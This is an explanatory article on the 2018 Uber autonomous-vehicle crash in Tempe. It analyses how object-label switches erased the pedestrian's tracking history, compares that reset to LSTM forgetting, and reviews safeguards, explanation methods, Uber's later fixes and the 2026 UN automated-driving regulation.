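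The erased tracking history is not on that list. The NTSB addressed it in a separate finding that Uber had not adequately managed the risk from its software's limitations, including its inability to classify Herzberg correctly and predict her path. The NTSB did not find that label switches caused the crash. But its finding on probable cause doesn't mean the software was blameless, since the operator's job was to catch this kind of failure. The NTSB does not determine legal liability. Prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable (Ryan et al., 2024, *What's my role?*).

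### Resetting a tracker and resetting a hidden state

According to the NTSB, the classifier combined data from lidar, radar and cameras, and a "prioritization schema" favoured some tracking methods over others and took account of how recent an observation was. Ryan et al. say the system used machine learning to detect and classify objects and predict their paths. The NTSB documents don't specify the type of network, give class probabilities or explain any particular switch. A classifier that judged every frame separately could have produced the same labels. The change at 5.2 seconds coincided with the first lidar detection, so it may reflect a change of sensor rather than a reassessment of the same evidence.

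The tracker's memory nevertheless resembles that of an LSTM. Let $n_t$ be the number of positions that the path predictor can use at step $t$. Then

$$n_t = f_t\,n_{t-1} + 1,$$

where $f_t$ is 1 if the label is unchanged and 0 if it has just switched. For the labels vehicle, vehicle, vehicle, other, vehicle, the count runs 1, 2, 3, 1, 1. The factor $f_t$ acts as a forget gate that is always fully open or fully closed.

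In an LSTM, a closing forget gate can erase evidence and so switch the label. In Tempe, however, the label switched first, and that switch erased the evidence of movement. Uber's engineers had also written the reset as a rule, which anyone with access to the code could find. An LSTM learns when to forget, so an engineer has to inspect the gate values or apply an attribution method to the label change to find out what was erased.

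The two kinds of reset could reinforce each other in a system whose classifier uses an object's speed as an input. A label switch would erase the speed estimate, and the missing estimate could cause another switch. The NTSB documents don't show whether this happened in Tempe.

A reset can be partial. The path predictor in *Trajectory Forecasting from Detection with Uncertainty-Aware Motion Encoding* (2022) accounts for uncertainty in matching successive detections when it updates its state. This helps when it is unclear whether two detections are the same object. Uber's software had a different problem, because it discarded Herzberg's history even though it kept tracking her.

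### Three safeguards against a wrong label

The simplest safeguard is to keep an object's history when its label changes. Herzberg's earlier positions were equally valid whether the system labelled her a vehicle, a bicycle or unknown. A new label is therefore no reason to discard an object's past positions, though it may be a reason to change its predicted goal.

A system can also decide to brake without settling what the object is. In a discussion among safety engineers, Peter Ladkin pointed out that the resets ruled out any rule to avoid an object on a collision course regardless of what it was. He thought a decent hazard analysis would have caught this. Replying to Ladkin in *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, Driscoll (2019) suggested that cars need only two classes for now: things they must not hit and things they can, such as blown snow or plastic bags. Two classes would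 still leave hard cases, and Driscoll doubted that cars would soon be able to tell a streak of blown snow from a hard-packed drift.

A system that is unsure what an object is can also assume the worst plausible class. A Cruise robotaxi did this in a 2023 crash in San Francisco, after a Nissan had hit a pedestrian in the next lane. According to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), the robotaxi stopped tracking her reliably two seconds before hitting her, and labelled her a pedestrian only intermittently after that. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) reports that its software treated unclassified "occupied space" as a pedestrian. But it detected the imminent collision with that space only 0.41 seconds before impact. The assumption was correct but came too late, so a cautious class is of little use unless the system also predicts movement early.

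The remaining safeguard is to pass the classifier's uncertainty on to the path predictor. *Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty* (Ivanovic, Lee and colleagues, 2021) describes a predictor that works this way. At every step, an LSTM reads an object's position, speed and acceleration together with the probability of each class. If the top class changes from "vehicle" at 0.51 to "bicycle" at 0.51, the class probabilities change slightly and the predictor keeps the object's history. The predictor performed better than existing methods when labels were uncertain, with no loss of overall accuracy.

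The same study found that the top class changed for 2.1% of all tracked objects in a large set of driving data from Lyft. Most of these switches were between "unknown" and a known class, as several were in Tempe. A majority vote over half a second corrected only 1% to 3% of them, because most of the wrong labels lasted longer than that. Lyft's classifier gave its top class an average probability above 90%, even though labels switched. Passing on such overconfident probabilities would help little, so this safeguard depends on calibration.

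The 2025 survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* found that path predictors still typically take only the most likely class as input.

### What an explanation could have offered

Explanations of label switches would have been most useful during testing. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told the NTSB that they had encountered people crossing outside crosswalks. Engineers could have searched the recordings for people whose label kept changing.

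In *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022) turned this kind of search into a formal test, with the Tempe crash as a motivating example. They require an object to get a class within one second of detection and keep that class until the object disappears. Software can check a recording for this without being given the true class. In a short street scene, it found a violation 0.08 seconds into the recording, when a cyclist's label changed to pedestrian. For a system that can't meet this requirement, they suggest a looser one, that the class be right in at least four of every five frames. Checking that does require the true class.

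If "other" counts as no class, the Tempe system had failed the strict requirement by about 3.8 seconds before impact. Its lidar label became "vehicle" one second after the first lidar detection, just in time, but then started to alternate. A steady label would have met the requirement even if it was wrong.

Once engineers had found the switches, explanations could have helped sort them by cause. If attribution traced the change in margin between "vehicle" and "other" to a few flickering lidar readings, the engineers could have looked for sensor noise. If it traced the change to the bicycle's frame at one step and Herzberg's body at the next, they could have added training examples of people pushing bicycles. If the label changed because the prioritization schema had moved from one sensor to another, attributing the network's output would have missed the cause, and a log of which sensor supplied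 each label would have been more useful. Engineers did not need any of these explanations to find the reset, which was in the code.

A written explanation would have been almost useless during the drive, because the whole sequence lasted 5.6 seconds and the operator was looking at her phone for most of it. A simple alarm for unstable labels could have helped more. If it had been set to sound at the third change within two seconds, it would have gone off about 3.8 seconds before impact. The NTSB estimated that full braking about two seconds before impact would still have stopped the car in time. The alarm would need only the labels as input, but it would also sound for many harmless objects, and operators might learn to ignore it.

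The NTSB could use the recorded labels and predicted paths to reconstruct what followed each switch, but not to determine why the classifier had switched. For that, investigators would need the original software and its sensor inputs. For a recurrent classifier, they would also need the hidden state at the start of the recording, or a recording that goes back to the first detection.

### What Uber changed, and what the rules require

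Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. Its software now kept an object's earlier positions when the label changed, and accounted for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. Uber also removed action suppression, let the system brake hard even when this could only make a collision less severe, left Volvo's emergency braking on, and put a second person back in each car.

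Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. The NTSB reports that the new version labelled Herzberg a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and began braking more than 4 seconds before impact. The simulation was Uber's own, and the new software included several changes, such as a better classifier, so the result doesn't show how much keeping the tracking history would have achieved alone.

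When the NTSB finished its investigation in 2019, the US had no federal safety standard for automated driving systems. A UN forum adopted the first global regulation on 24 June 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027 (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). Manufacturers must run an audited safety management system, test their vehicles in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and monitor them in use. They must also present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe (GlobalAutoRegs summary, *ADS*, 2026). China is preparing mandatory national standards with more detailed technical requirements (Xinhua, *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems*, 2026).

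These published summaries include no limit on how often an object's label may change and no requirement to explain a change. The UN rules rely more on the safety case and on monitoring than on fixed pass-or-fail tests, according to a GlobalAutoRegs record of the negotiations. A manufacturer could therefore include a requirement like Hekmatnejad and colleagues' in its safety case, and an assessor could ask what the path predictor does when a label changes.

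The rules also require a data recorder. A GlobalAutoRegs entry from May 2026 describes a proposal to store images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. That would have covered the 5.6 seconds before impact in Tempe, but images of Herzberg crossing the road would not have shown that the software was discarding her earlier positions. The NTSB could trace the effect of this because Uber's system had also recorded its labels and predicted paths.
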